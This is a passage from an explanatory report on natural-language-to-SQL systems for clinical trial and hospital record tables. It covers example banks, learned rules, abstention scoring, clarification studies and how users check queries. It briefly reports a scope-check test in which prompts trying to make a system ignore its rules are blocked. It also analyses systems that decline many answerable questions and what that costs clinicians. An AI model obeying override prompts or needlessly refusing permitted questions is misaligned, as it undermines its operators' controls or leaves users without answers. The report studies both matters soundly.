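Some of these questions are harder for any system, so the stored queries don't explain the whole difference. But the advantage over other ways of using old queries was also largest for the first two types. Accuracy fell from 56.7% for questions based on one stored query to 29.7% for those that combined several. Finding the right examples was often not enough, because the model still had to combine them.

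More examples can even make the result worse. In their tests on patient records, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi gave models examples of single criteria, examples of complete patient groups, or both. These are the F1 scores for finding the right patients:

| model | no examples | single criteria | complete groups | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 58.4 | 69.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.4 | 41.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
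| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 31.7 | 72.1 | 65.7 |

Examples of complete groups greatly helped every model in the table. Adding examples of single criteria then helped Claude and Gemini but lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.4 points. The researchers suggest that the longer prompt may have caused the drop. Current models handle long prompts better, but it still makes sense to test the number and type of examples for each model.

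### How the bank grows

In FD-NL2SQL, an expert can accept, edit or reject each generated query. The system adds accepted and edited queries, with their questions, to the bank and can retrieve them from then on.

The system also creates new examples automatically. A program makes a single change to an approved query, such as replacing "=" with ">=", switching to a similar field or changing a year. If the new query runs and returns at least one row, a language model writes a matching question and the system stores the pair. No expert has to approve the pair, so a trace should label these examples separately. Otherwise, an auditor may assume that an expert checked them.

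The rule about returning rows removes many broken queries, but also correct ones about things that no trial in the table has studied. Take two approved queries on the fictional table, both for phase 3 trials of PD-1 inhibitors, one in renal cell cancer and one in melanoma:

| change | renal cell query | melanoma query |
|---|---|---|
| drug class becomes "PD-L1" | returns R6, kept | returns nothing, discarded |
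| phase becomes 2 | returns R7, kept | returns nothing, discarded |

The renal cell query produces two new examples and the melanoma query produces none, although all four changes make sense. The same happens with rare cancers in a real table. When a cancer has only one or two trials, most changes to the query return an empty result, so the bank fills up with examples about common cancers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

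The discarded melanoma queries also correctly returned no results, because the table contains no such trials. People who plan new trials often look for these gaps. The system could keep a query that returns no results if every value in it exists in the table and an expert confirms that the conditions are right.

Neither team has published a test of how these automatic examples affect accuracy. Roy Choudhury and colleagues did not use them in their tests of FD-SCoPE. The best evidence on growing a bank of examples comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system that writes code to answer questions about hospital records. The system used GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 examples and worked through 2,392 questions.

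| what the system stored | accuracy | examples at the end |
|---|---|---|
| nothing new | 16.9% | 100 |
| every answer | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| answers that a language model accepted | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| answers that matched the reference | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| as above, with regular deletion of unhelpful examples | 42.9% | 248 |

Storing every answer was worse than storing none. The more closely a new question resembled a stored one, the more closely the system's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. If the system then stored the new answer, it could repeat those mistakes in later answers.

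The 38.9% represents strict human review, but the researchers simulated that review by comparing answers with the reference, which a clinician doesn't have. A clinician shown the obvious kidney cancer query and its answer might well approve both. The system would then retrieve that query, which accepts only "Renal cell", as an expert-approved example for the next question about kidney cancer.

### Programs learned from corrections

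FD-SCoPE also learns from corrections to derived attributes. After a query selects the trials, the system needs a rule for deriving the attribute, such as one that maps nivolumab to PD-1, atezolizumab to PD-L1 and ipilimumab to CTLA-4. It tries to write this rule as a derivation program, a single line of Python that it can store and reuse. If it can't find an acceptable program, the language model works out the value for each row.

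The system reused a stored program for 1,053 of the 1,500 questions about derived attributes. Before any feedback, removing the programs barely changed accuracy (F1 for the derived values was 77.9% without them and 78.0% with them). Their advantage is that an expert can inspect and correct one program instead of hundreds of separate answers.

The system has two main tests for accepting a program:

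| when | what the program must reproduce | minimum agreement |
|---|---|---|
| while answering a question | the language model's own answers for up to six rows | 85% |
| after expert corrections | the corrected values, including some kept back for testing | 90% |

With six rows, the 85% threshold means that all six must agree, because five out of six is only 83%. Even so, if a program fails on a kind of entry that makes up 10% of the rows, a random sample of six will miss the problem about 53% of the time. The check also only compares the program with the language model, so it can't catch a mistake that both make.

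The second test is stronger because it uses corrected values. If there are at least six different values, the system keeps back 30% and writes the program from the rest. The program must then reach 90% on both parts. With ten values, it has to get all of them right. With 40, it could get two of the 28 values it learned from wrong, and one of the 12 it had not seen. Each value counts once, however many trials contain it, so a single error on a common drug could affect many rows. (For some lookup lists, where testing on unseen values is impossible, the system uses all the values and requires 95%.)

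To test the effect of feedback, Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave the system the reference answers to 299 questions as if they were expert corrections. The system learned 24 programs and stored 72 approved queries. On 1,201 other questions, F1 for the derived values rose from 77.9% to 84.9%, a gain of 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.6).

The programs also worked on new trials. In a second test, the system learned from corrections to only half of the trials, and its accuracy on individual values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

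Most of the gain came from a few question types. F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1% for dosing schedules and from 56.0% to 88.8% for platinum drugs. F1 changed by less than one point for 20 of the 31 types. None of the five systems scored above 24% on dosing schedules without feedback, so part of what FD-SCoPE learned may have been the format of the reference answers.

The corrections did not improve the choice of trials. F1 for selecting the right records was 88.1% before and after, despite the 72 stored queries. The system already found nearly all the relevant records on these questions, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would recover a missed trial like C.

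Simulated corrections are also more consistent than real ones, because clinicians may disagree, make mistakes or correct only the errors they notice. No clinician used the system in this study.

### When the system reuses the wrong rule

After feedback, the system did much worse on one type of question, which concerned anti-VEGF drugs. These drugs block a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. The system's score on the 17 held-out questions about them fell from 100% to 5.9% because it reused a rule it had learned for a related type of question. Without this failure, the overall gain across all 1,201 questions would have been about 1.3 points higher, at about 8.3 points.

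The paper does not name the other type, but a rule for tyrosine kinase inhibitors shows how this could happen. These drugs block signals inside cells, and some also act against VEGF. For a trial that combined atezolizumab with bevacizumab, a rule that lists tyrosine kinase inhibitors would correctly return nothing, because bevacizumab is an antibody. If the system used that rule to list anti-VEGF drugs, it would miss bevacizumab.

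A higher acceptance threshold would not prevent this, because the rule could work perfectly for the questions it came from. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, warn that a rule that works for one task may depend on conditions absent from another. They propose storing records of past tasks but writing new guidance for each new task and discarding it afterwards. In all nine of their comparisons, which covered household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, this did better than storing rules. The drawback for a clinical table is that an expert would have to review new guidance for every question.

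Roy Choudhury and colleagues instead hold that an expert must approve each rule with its validation record in view. The record should show the type of question the rule came from, the field it reads, and how well it performed on held-out values. FD-SCoPE also has the model describe each learned program in one sentence that a clinician can check. An expert who saw "lists tyrosine kinase inhibitors" next to a question about anti-VEGF drugs could stop the mistake.

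For that to work, the expert has to see the description when the system uses the rule. Approving the rule when the system first stores it is not enough, since the rule may be correct then. The system could also rerun old questions with known answers before it starts using a new rule. The team assigned 20% of each type of question to feedback, so about four anti-VEGF questions with known answers should have been available. A drop in accuracy on those four would probably have revealed the problem before it affected the other 17.

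Stored queries need the same kind of check when the table changes. If reviewers change "PD1" to "PD-1", every approved example with the old spelling becomes misleading, even though it was correct when an expert approved it. Rerunning the stored queries after each update would find these examples, because queries that used to return trials would return none.

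## When the system should ask a question back or decline

Nearly all the tests so far reward a system only for returning a query. Sometimes the system should instead ask the clinician what they meant, or abstain, which means declining to answer when its query would probably be wrong. The best response depends on why the question is difficult.

### Ambiguous, unanswerable or just hard

These three questions about the fictional table are difficult for different reasons:

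| question | difficulty | best response |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the kidney cancer trials were large? | ambiguous: "large" has no fixed meaning | ask how many participants count as large |
| Did trial D enrol more than 500 people? | unanswerable: the enrolment figure is missing | decline and give the reason |
| Which phase 3 trials of a PD-1 inhibitor in kidney cancer enrolled more than 500 people? | answerable, but a model is likely to miss trial C | look through the stored cancer types again |

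Only the clinician can say what "large" means in the ambiguous question. The answer is trials A, B, C, E and F if it means more than 500 people, but only A and C if it means more than 750.

Asking the clinician about trial D wouldn't help, because they don't have the missing figure either. The system also can't answer "Which trials improved survival?" for any trial, because the table has no field for results. An empty result does answer the question, because it means that no trial matches.

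The table contains everything the system needs to include trial C in its answer to the long kidney cancer question. If the system declined, it would avoid giving an incomplete answer, but finding the label "RCC" would be better.

*LatentRefusal* and many other papers separate ambiguous from unanswerable questions in a similar way. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark for hospital records, tests a second system that checks a query before the user relies on it. This second system can keep the query, correct it, ask the user to clarify the question, or reject the question as unanswerable.

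A system that can't ask for clarification has to guess what an ambiguous question means. In the FD-SCoPE tests, 46 questions concerned the role of a trial's endpoint without stating which endpoint field was meant. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report that FD-SCoPE scored 0% on these questions, both before and after feedback. Three of the four alternative systems also scored 0%, and the fourth scored 40%. A clinician could have resolved the ambiguity in a few words, but the systems had no way to ask during the test and would have received no credit for asking.

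### Scoring a system that can decline

Hospital staff ask questions that their databases can't answer. For the benchmark *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) polled 222 staff at a South Korean university hospital. Some questions required outside knowledge, such as which drug to avoid during a certain procedure, and others were about information the database doesn't store, such as a patient's next visit. The team kept questions like these to test whether a system would decline them.

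A competition in 2024 used an updated version of the benchmark, with 1,167 test questions, of which 233 were unanswerable. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe its reliability score, which gives each question one of five outcomes:

| question | what the system does | points |
|---|---|---|
| answerable | answers correctly | 1 |
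| answerable | declines | 0 |
| answerable | answers incorrectly | −c |
| unanswerable | declines | 1 |
| unanswerable | answers anyway | −c |

The penalty c is the number of correct responses that one mistake cancels out. The main ranking used a penalty of 10. The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage.

Suppose two systems each receive 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, and both correctly decline all 20. They differ on the other 80:

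| | system 1 | system 2 | declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| right answers | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| wrong answers | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| answerable questions declined | 0 | 18 | 80 |
| score without a penalty | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| score with a penalty of 10 | −10 | 60 | 20 |

With the penalty, system 1 scores lower than a system that never answers. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, system 1 scores 90 − 10c and system 2 scores 80 − 2c. System 1 is therefore the better choice only when c is less than 1.25.

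The winning team, from LG AI Research and KAIST, scored 88.17 without a penalty and 81.32 with a penalty of 10. The difference of 6.85 points comes entirely from wrong attempts. Each one costs 10 ÷ 1,167 of the total, or 0.857 points, so the system must have made 8. The same arithmetic gives the counts for other teams:

| team | how the system decided to decline | right responses | wrong attempts | answerable questions declined |
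|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research and KAIST | model trained on unanswerable questions that a model had labelled | 1,029 | 8 | 130 |
| PromptMind | three models had to agree | 964 | 9 | 194 |
| ProbGate | probability threshold | 956 | 9 | 202 |
| KU-DMIS | repeated sampling | 841 | 15 | 311 |
| Project PRIMUS | small model with examples in its prompt | 165 | 849 | 153 |

(Right responses include correctly declined questions.)

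The winner made only eight wrong attempts, but it also declined about 14% of the answerable questions. KU-DMIS declined a third of the answerable questions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the leading teams used versions of ChatGPT from that time, and the test was easier than real use in some ways. Teams had 5,124 training examples, and 100 of the 134 templates behind the answerable test questions also appeared in training. In *KU-DMIS at EHRSQL 2024*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) sorted the 450 unanswerable training questions into three groups. In 252 of them (56%), the patient number was the wrong length, which a program can detect by counting digits. The others needed outside knowledge or missing data. However, the organisers added harder unanswerable questions to the test set.

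### Agreement, probability and repeated sampling

The three middle teams in the table used methods that are still common. All three look for signs that the model is unsure.

PromptMind's system returned a query only if three models agreed. For example, if two models answer the kidney cancer question with a query for "Renal cell" and the third also includes "RCC", the queries return different trials, so the system declines. But if all three omit "RCC", they agree, and the system returns an incomplete answer instead of declining.

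A probability threshold uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Their product is the probability of the whole query, but it falls as the query gets longer. If every token has a probability of 99%, a query of 40 tokens has a probability of 67% and one of 200 tokens has a probability of 13%. A fixed threshold on the product would therefore reject many good long queries. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities avoids this, but one very uncertain token among many certain ones may barely change the average.

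Repeated sampling means running the same model several times, with some randomness, and comparing the answers. If the model accepts only "Renal cell" 70% of the time and both labels 30% of the time, five samples will all agree only about 17% of the time, so requiring full agreement would usually flag the problem. But if the model overlooks "RCC" 99% of the time, all five samples will agree about 95% of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer. None of these methods can detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

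The KU-DMIS paper shows what this caution costs. Kim and colleagues tested a single model, the same model with questions reworded to resemble the training templates, and a majority vote over several results:

| version | right responses | wrong attempts | answerable questions declined | score with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single model | 911 | 75 | 181 | 13.80 |
| single model, reworded questions | 940 | 47 | 180 | 40.27 |
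| majority vote | 841 | 15 | 311 | 59.21 |

Compared with the reworded single model, the vote avoided 32 wrong attempts but lost 99 right responses. That is worthwhile only if a wrong attempt does more harm than losing about three right responses. Rewording the questions reduced mistakes without this trade-off, so it makes sense to improve the queries before making a system decline more often.

It is simpler to tell the model in its prompt when to decline. *LatentRefusal* (2026) warns that the result depends on the prompt's wording and that the method can fail exactly when the model invents something. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, the paper instead looks inside the model for signs that a question is unanswerable, before the model writes any SQL. *AbstentionBench* (2025), however, found that although reasoning models of the time did badly on unanswerable questions,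 describing in the prompt when to decline helped without making them much less willing to answer other questions.

### Choosing a threshold

If a system knows how likely its answer is to be right, the penalty determines when it should answer. With a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × c on average, and declining an answerable question is worth 0. The system should therefore answer if:

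- p ≥ c ÷ (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, the system should answer when it is at least 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 80% if a wrong answer loses 4 points, and to 90% if it loses 9.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given an 80% estimate are right. Song and colleagues tried this on 2,101 questions from the original EHRSQL. They trained two small classifiers to read a system's reasoning, SQL and results. One estimates whether the question is answerable, and the other estimates whether the answer is right. They then calibrated the estimates on separate questions.

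With GPT-4o and a penalty of 1, the reliability score rose from 0.08 to 0.24 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). The system answered 55% of questions, down from 84%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 54% to 69%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones.

With penalties of 4 and 9, the system declined almost everything and scored about 0.03, the same as a system that never answers. Without the classifiers, GPT-4o scored −3.02 at the higher penalty. Declining was the right decision for such an unreliable system, but it left the user with almost no answers. A more accurate model would have more answers worth returning.

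Refusing every question scored 0.03 on Song and colleagues' test and 20 points (0.20) in the 2024 competition. These scores can't be compared because only 3% of the test questions were unanswerable, while 20% of the competition's were.

Calibration also depends on the labels that mark earlier answers as right or wrong. Liu and colleagues found that execution labels determine the risk reported by conformal abstention methods, which set their threshold to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. If the reference queries behind those labels are faulty, as many are in BIRD, a system could appear to meet its limit and still give users wrong answers more often than the limit allows.

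EHRSQL remains difficult for more recent systems. In *LABFACTORY*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build a system that compares several candidate queries and can decline to answer. It got 54.7% of 1,000 questions right, while GPT-4o scored 32% on a public leaderboard. Wu and colleagues published only the builds that beat their reference scores. They did not give a reliability score, so the remaining 45.3% could be wrong answers, unnecessary refusals or both.

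### Asking a simulated user

When a system can ask questions, researchers often use a language model to answer them. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark with 366 tasks on two hospital databases. The simulated user starts with a vague question, and the system has to find out what the user wants, match their words to stored values and write the query. The user might ask for "some statistics" and explain only later that they want a percentage.

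The team ran each task five times. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models in the 2025 test:

| conversation | tasks | average success | right at least once | right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user adds details one at a time | 286 | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |
| user changes the request depending on the answers | 80 | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |

The model could usually complete the first type of task, but it failed at least one of five attempts on more than a third of them. The simulated user's wording also varied between runs, which may explain some of the inconsistency. That inconsistency still matters in real use because two clinicians rarely phrase a question the same way.

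*ABISS* (2026) also uses a simulated user, and grades whether the system correctly explains why a question can't be answered. This is useful because a system can decline for the wrong reason. If it reported that the question was unclear when the table had no enrolment figure for trial D, the clinician might waste time rephrasing.

### A study with physicians

Simulated users don't show how often real users need to clarify their questions. Lee, Yoo and colleagues tested this in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) with 14 physicians who regularly used health records but mostly knew little SQL.

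Each physician used two interfaces to the MIMIC-IV demonstration database, both running GPT-5.4, in random order. The single-turn interface guessed what an unclear question meant, then answered it and explained its interpretation. The conversational interface asked for clarification before writing the SQL, accepted follow-up questions and suggested further analyses. The physicians first chose three questions from a prepared set of 45, then asked whatever they liked.

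For the analysis of conversations, the team added logs from seven healthcare professionals in two pilot studies, which made 21 people in all. It counted how often the conversational interface asked for clarification:

| what the user had just sent | requests for clarification | rate |
|---|---|---|
| a freely written question | 40 of 161 | 24.8% |
| a prepared question | 1 of 56 | 1.8% |
| a follow-up that the system had suggested | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |
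| a reply to an earlier request for clarification | 6 of 46 | 13.0% |

The prepared questions were highly specific, like those in most benchmarks, so a benchmark of this kind would have almost entirely missed the need to clarify. The system asked for clarification 24.8% of the time, but this may differ from how often it should have asked, because it may have guessed at some ambiguous questions and asked about some clear ones.

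The requests led to 42 exchanges. The team sorted them by what was unclear:

| what was unclear | exchanges | example | needs clinical or record-keeping knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| which patients to include | 15 | how recent "most recently admitted" is | yes |
| how to define a measure | 10 | whether "regional distribution" refers to home address, insurance or something else | yes |
| how to group or count | 8 | whether to give a summary for each age group or individual values | no |
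| whether the database or method could support the request | 5 | a comparison with other countries, for which the database has no data | no |
| which record to use | 2 | whether "prescription" means that a doctor ordered a drug or that the patient received it | yes |
| what an earlier message referred to | 2 | "the association above" | no |

Of the 42 exchanges, 27 (64.3%) depended on clinical or record-keeping knowledge. A general-purpose model might not detect that a drug order and a drug administration are in different tables, or that the difference matters. One reply was enough in 36 exchanges, four took two or three, and two ended without a reply.

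Only five exchanges concerned something the database or the proposed method couldn't do. That is a far smaller share than in the 2024 competition, where 20% of questions were unanswerable. However, participants could browse the tables before asking, and the system may have missed some unanswerable questions.

The physicians preferred the conversational interface. It averaged 85.9 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, compared with 68.2 for the single-turn interface. The average for software in general is about 68. The conversational interface also scored higher for usefulness (4.82 vs. 3.16 out of 5) and intention to use (4.62 vs. 2.67). Anxiety was low with both interfaces and did not differ significantly.

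Thirteen of the 14 found the conversational interface much more satisfying than the single-turn one, and the other found it somewhat more satisfying. For real use, 12 preferred the conversational interface and two would use both, depending on the task. Ten trusted its results more, and four trusted both equally.

The study team then checked 186 of the conversational answers from the second part of the study and judged 134 (72.0%) correct. Some of the errors would be hard to notice from the result. One search for epinephrine also matched norepinephrine, a different drug, and other queries counted hospital admissions instead of patients. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, the system had carried over a mistake from earlier in the conversation. A wrong definition of the patient group, for example, could affect every answer that followed.

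Lee and colleagues conclude that conversation is a practical requirement for this kind of access to records. The evidence that the physicians preferred conversation is strong despite the small sample. There is much less evidence that it made the answers more accurate, because the team did not score the single-turn answers to the physicians' own questions. The conversational interface also offered follow-up questions and suggestions, so clarification may explain only part of its advantage.

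The database contained only 100 patients, and a full hospital database would probably raise more questions about codes and definitions. The study collected ratings but did not test whether the physicians noticed errors, so their greater trust can't replace checking the answers.

### What FD-SCoPE declines

FD-SCoPE has a simpler way of declining. Before it writes a query, fixed text patterns screen out requests that fall outside its purpose. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested this scope check with 46 prompts:

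| type of prompt | prompts | declined with the check on | declined with the check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| request to change the table | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| attempt to make the system ignore its rules | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| request for clinical advice | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| request for data on individual patients | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| valid question about the evidence | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The check made every decision correctly, but the team wrote the prompts alongside it and describes the result as a functional check, not an estimate of real-world safety. The test was also small. Even if its 10 valid questions were a random sample of what clinicians ask, a system that wrongly declined a quarter of all valid questions would have about a 6% chance of answering all 10.

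With the check off, the system answered all eight requests for clinical advice with a read-only query. Someone who asks which drug to give a patient could mistake a list of trials for a recommendation.

The scope check also doesn't handle the questions about trial D or "large" trials. It filters out forbidden requests, and these are legitimate questions about the evidence, so it should let them through. Roy Choudhury and colleagues leave to future work calibrated abstention on questions that the table can't answer.

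### The cost of asking or declining too often

The reliability score seems to favor asking over guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, asking a clarifying question first reduces that by a tenth, and the clinician's reply always leads to a right answer. Asking then scores 0.9. If p is the probability that the system has correctly guessed what the clinician meant, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, guessing scores 11p − 10 on average. That exceeds 0.9 only if the system is more than 99% sure of the clinician's meaning. With a penalty of 1, it still has to be more than 95% sure.

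This calculation assumes that every clarifying question imposes the same small burden, but people may lose patience after several. Some participants in the physician study complained of excessive clarification, and two said they would still use the single-turn interface for simple questions. The system also asked for further clarification after 13% of replies.

The system can avoid some clarifying questions. If a clinician asks how many phase 3 "studies" of a PD-1 inhibitor the fictional table contains, the answer is five if "studies" means trials and six if it means records. The system can give both numbers and explain the difference. It also doesn't need to ask if it can run a query for each reading and the results are the same. For the "large" trials, it could list every kidney cancer trial with its enrolment and let the clinician choose the cutoff.

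The physician study cannot show whether this works better than asking first. Its single-turn interface displayed its interpretation of each question, but the physicians couldn't correct that interpretation without starting again. A fairer comparison would let users reply in both versions and change only whether the system asks before it answers.

When a system declines too often, the clinician has to return to the analyst, give up, or try a general chatbot that has no access to the table. A system that declines a third of answerable questions, as KU-DMIS did, might save little of the analyst's time. If it also gives no reason, the clinician can't tell whether it declined because the table lacks the data or because its confidence was low.

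The system can often decline just part of a question. For the kidney cancer question, it could return trials A, B and C, and add that trial D meets the other three conditions but has no enrolment figure. The clinician could then look up that number in the trial's publication.

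## How people check a query before using its answer

A clinician can audit a query from its trace only if they can tell when its conditions don't fit the question. Researchers have tested this ability since at least 2020, but mostly with crowd workers, students and analysts, and often with models now outdated.

### People who don't know SQL

Elgohary, Hosseini and Hassan Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, had ten crowd workers without SQL skills judge 5,409 generated queries. For each one, they saw the question, a plain-English explanation of the query, and the names, columns and first two rows of the tables. They decided whether the query answered the question and, if it didn't, described the mistake.

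The workers recognised 96.4% of the 427 queries that the team knew were correct. They also accepted 279 of the 4,982 queries that did not match the reference query. The team found that 95.5% of those 279 were valid queries that answered the question in a different way. The workers therefore accepted about 13 wrong queries, fewer than 1 in 300.

Clinicians checking queries from a current system are unlikely to do as well as these workers. More than nine in ten of the queries the workers saw did not match the reference, so they had good reason to be suspicious. The 2019 model mostly chose wrong tables or columns, which are easy to see in an explanation, whereas a current system gives mostly correct queries with an occasional subtle mistake. The overview of the data might not help clinicians either. In the fictional table, the first two rows both have the cancer type "Renal cell", so they would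 not show that other rows use "RCC".

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a system that lets users correct a query by editing its explanation. STEPS uses fixed rules to turn each part of a query into a sentence. When a user edits a sentence, the system rewrites only that part of the query. The team compared STEPS with two older tools in a study of 24 people, ten of whom had never used SQL. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to complete up to eight tasks.

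| tool | how users correct a query | tasks completed | tasks correct | share of completed tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | edit the explanation | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| DIY | choose alternatives from menus | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| MISP | answer multiple-choice questions | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

People who had never used SQL did about as well as the others, although only four participants were experts. Even with STEPS, about one in seven queries that participants considered finished was wrong.

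The participants could not edit the SQL directly, so the study doesn't show whether STEPS is better than direct editing. Ning and colleagues (2024) did include direct editing in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, where they asked 26 people, nine of them SQL novices, to fix wrong queries. Participants fixed 55% by direct editing and between 53% and 60% with a chatbot, a diagram or a step-by-step explanation. These differences were not significant. On the hardest queries, participants fixed an average of 30%.

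Every query in that study was wrong, so the study measured how well people repair queries rather than whether they notice errors. The team also excluded the queries that participants left unchanged, less than 10% of the total. Participants may have missed mistakes in some of those.

### People who know SQL

The problem remains even when people know SQL. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) randomly assigned 20 people with SQL skills to two groups of ten. One group used a commercial text-to-SQL system based on GPT-4o, and the other wrote queries by hand. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints about which fields to use.

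| | language model | by hand |
|---|---|---|
| correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| wrong answers | 65 | 43 |
| wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
| correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The model made people about 31% faster. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of the difference came from one participant whose system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Participants could see and edit every query, but they still submitted 34 plausible wrong answers.

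One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the model submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of 21 because it also counted authors with the surname Adams. Anyone who had listed the 39 names would probably have noticed the error, since they included Douglas Adams.

Ipeirotis and Zheng also recorded what participants said as they worked, and 11 recordings were clear enough to analyse. People using the model answered correctly 57% of the time when they said something positive during a task, and 38% when they didn't. For people writing queries by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference was significant. Confusion seemed more informative, as people who sounded confused were right less often than those who didn't, both with the model (31% against 67%) and by hand (57% against 88%). With so few recordings,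 this is only a hint that doubts deserve more attention than confidence.

Newer models can fix most broken queries, but people don't always give them the information they need. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, half of them with less than a year of SQL experience, tried to repair complex queries. With help from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, they finished 32 of 43 tasks, and 23 of the finished queries were correct. In a separate test without participants, GPT-5.4 repaired the same queries correctly 90% to 100% of the time.

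One likely reason for the gap is that only 5 of the 60 prompts about SQL gave the model the full query, the task and the column information. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. Participants also spent a median of only 1.3 minutes per task on the final check, compared with 5.5 minutes on understanding the question and the query.

None of these studies tested clinicians. The 2026 physician study measured trust but not whether physicians noticed errors, although they did want to check answers. Lee and colleagues report that the main complaint about the single-turn interface was that users could not ask a follow-up question to verify or refine a result.

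Clinicians may therefore rely on wrong answers, but none of these studies measured how often this happens. Researchers could test it directly by giving clinicians a mix of correct and subtly wrong answers about a familiar table, without saying how many were wrong, and counting how many wrong answers they accepted.

### Removing one condition at a time

It is hard to notice a missing trial by reading a query. It is easier to look at the records that the query almost returned. To find them, remove one condition, keep the others and see which new records appear. For the kidney cancer query, this gives:

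| condition removed | records that appear | what the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| cancer type is "Renal cell" | R4 (trial C), R8 (trial G) | trial C has the label "RCC" and belongs in the answer; trial G is in melanoma |
| drug class is "PD1" | R6 (trial E) | a PD-L1 inhibitor, correctly left out |
| phase is 3 | R7 (trial F) | a phase 2 trial, correctly left out |
| enrolled is more than 500 | R5 (trial D) | no enrolment figure, so someone has to look it up |

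With four short queries and five records to read, the clinician finds both trial C and trial D. A program can write these queries without a language model. This one returns only the records that the condition on cancer type keeps out:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM trials
WHERE "drug class" = 'PD1'
  AND phase = 3
  AND enrolled > 500
  AND ("cancer type" <> 'Renal cell'
       OR "cancer type" IS NULL);
```

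Without the last line, this query too would omit records with no cancer type. A clinician could also ask the language model to repeat the question without one condition, but the model might change something else as well.

On a large table, removing the cancer type filter from a query could add hundreds of records to the results. Instead of showing those records, the system can list each cancer type found in them once. In this example, the list would be "Melanoma" and "RCC", and the clinician would only have to recognise "RCC".

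This test misses a record that fails two conditions. If trial C had the label "RCC" and also lacked an enrolment figure, removing either condition alone would not return it. Removing conditions in pairs would return it, but four conditions make six pairs, and the lists would be longer.

### Returned records, stored values and known trials

Removing conditions from a query can't reveal that a condition is missing. If the query doesn't test the drug class, trial E is already in the answer, and the clinician can find it by reading each returned record in full. Reading only the fields that the query filters on wouldn't be enough, because the drug class wouldn't be among them. For a count, as in the question about authors named Adam, the clinician should ask to see the records that were counted.

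Another quick check is to list every value stored in each field that the query uses, with the number of records:

| field | stored values (records) |
|---|---|
| cancer type | Renal cell (6), RCC (1), Melanoma (1) |
| drug class | PD1 (7), PD-L1 (1) |
| phase | 3 (7), 2 (1) |
| enrolled | 520 to 900 (7), missing (1) |

The first row shows the second label for kidney cancer, and the last row shows the missing number. Unlike removing conditions one at a time, this check would still find "RCC" if trial C had no enrolment figure. The check is less practical for a field with thousands of values, such as diagnosis codes in hospital records.

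Clinicians can also test a query with trials they already know belong in the answer. They should name these trials before they see the result, so that it doesn't influence their choice. For the kidney cancer question, this test will reveal the problem only if they name trial C.

Suppose 30 trials belong in an answer and the query misses three of them. If the known trials are a random selection of the 30, a set of five has a 43% chance of including at least one of the missing trials, and a set of ten has a 72% chance. The real chances may be lower, because the trials people remember are often large and famous, and may be less likely to have unusual labels.

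Checking whether a query returns a known trial works much better when the query misses nearly everything. When FD-SCoPE didn't find exactly the right records for an IOTOX question about recorded fields, it returned on average only about 11% of the records in the reference answer. In those cases, a record chosen at random from the reference answer would have been missing from the results about 89% of the time, so checking for even one known trial is worthwhile.

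The table below applies these checks to the seven silent errors on the fictional table.

| error | remove each condition | read the returned records in full | list the stored values | look for known trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts "Renal cell" but not "RCC" | yes | no | yes | only if C is known |
| leaves out trial D because its enrolment is missing | yes | no | yes | only if D is known |
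| counts publications as trials | no | yes | no | no |
| doesn't test the drug class | no | yes | no | no |
| also requires a follow-up publication | yes | no | no | only if B is known |
| looks for "PD1" under cancer type | yes | no | yes | yes |
| looks for "PD-1" instead of "PD1" | yes | no | yes | yes |

No single check reveals all seven errors, but they can all be found by both removing each condition and reading the returned records. This result depends on the table being small, errors occurring one at a time, and the reader knowing what the labels mean.

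### Writing a second query

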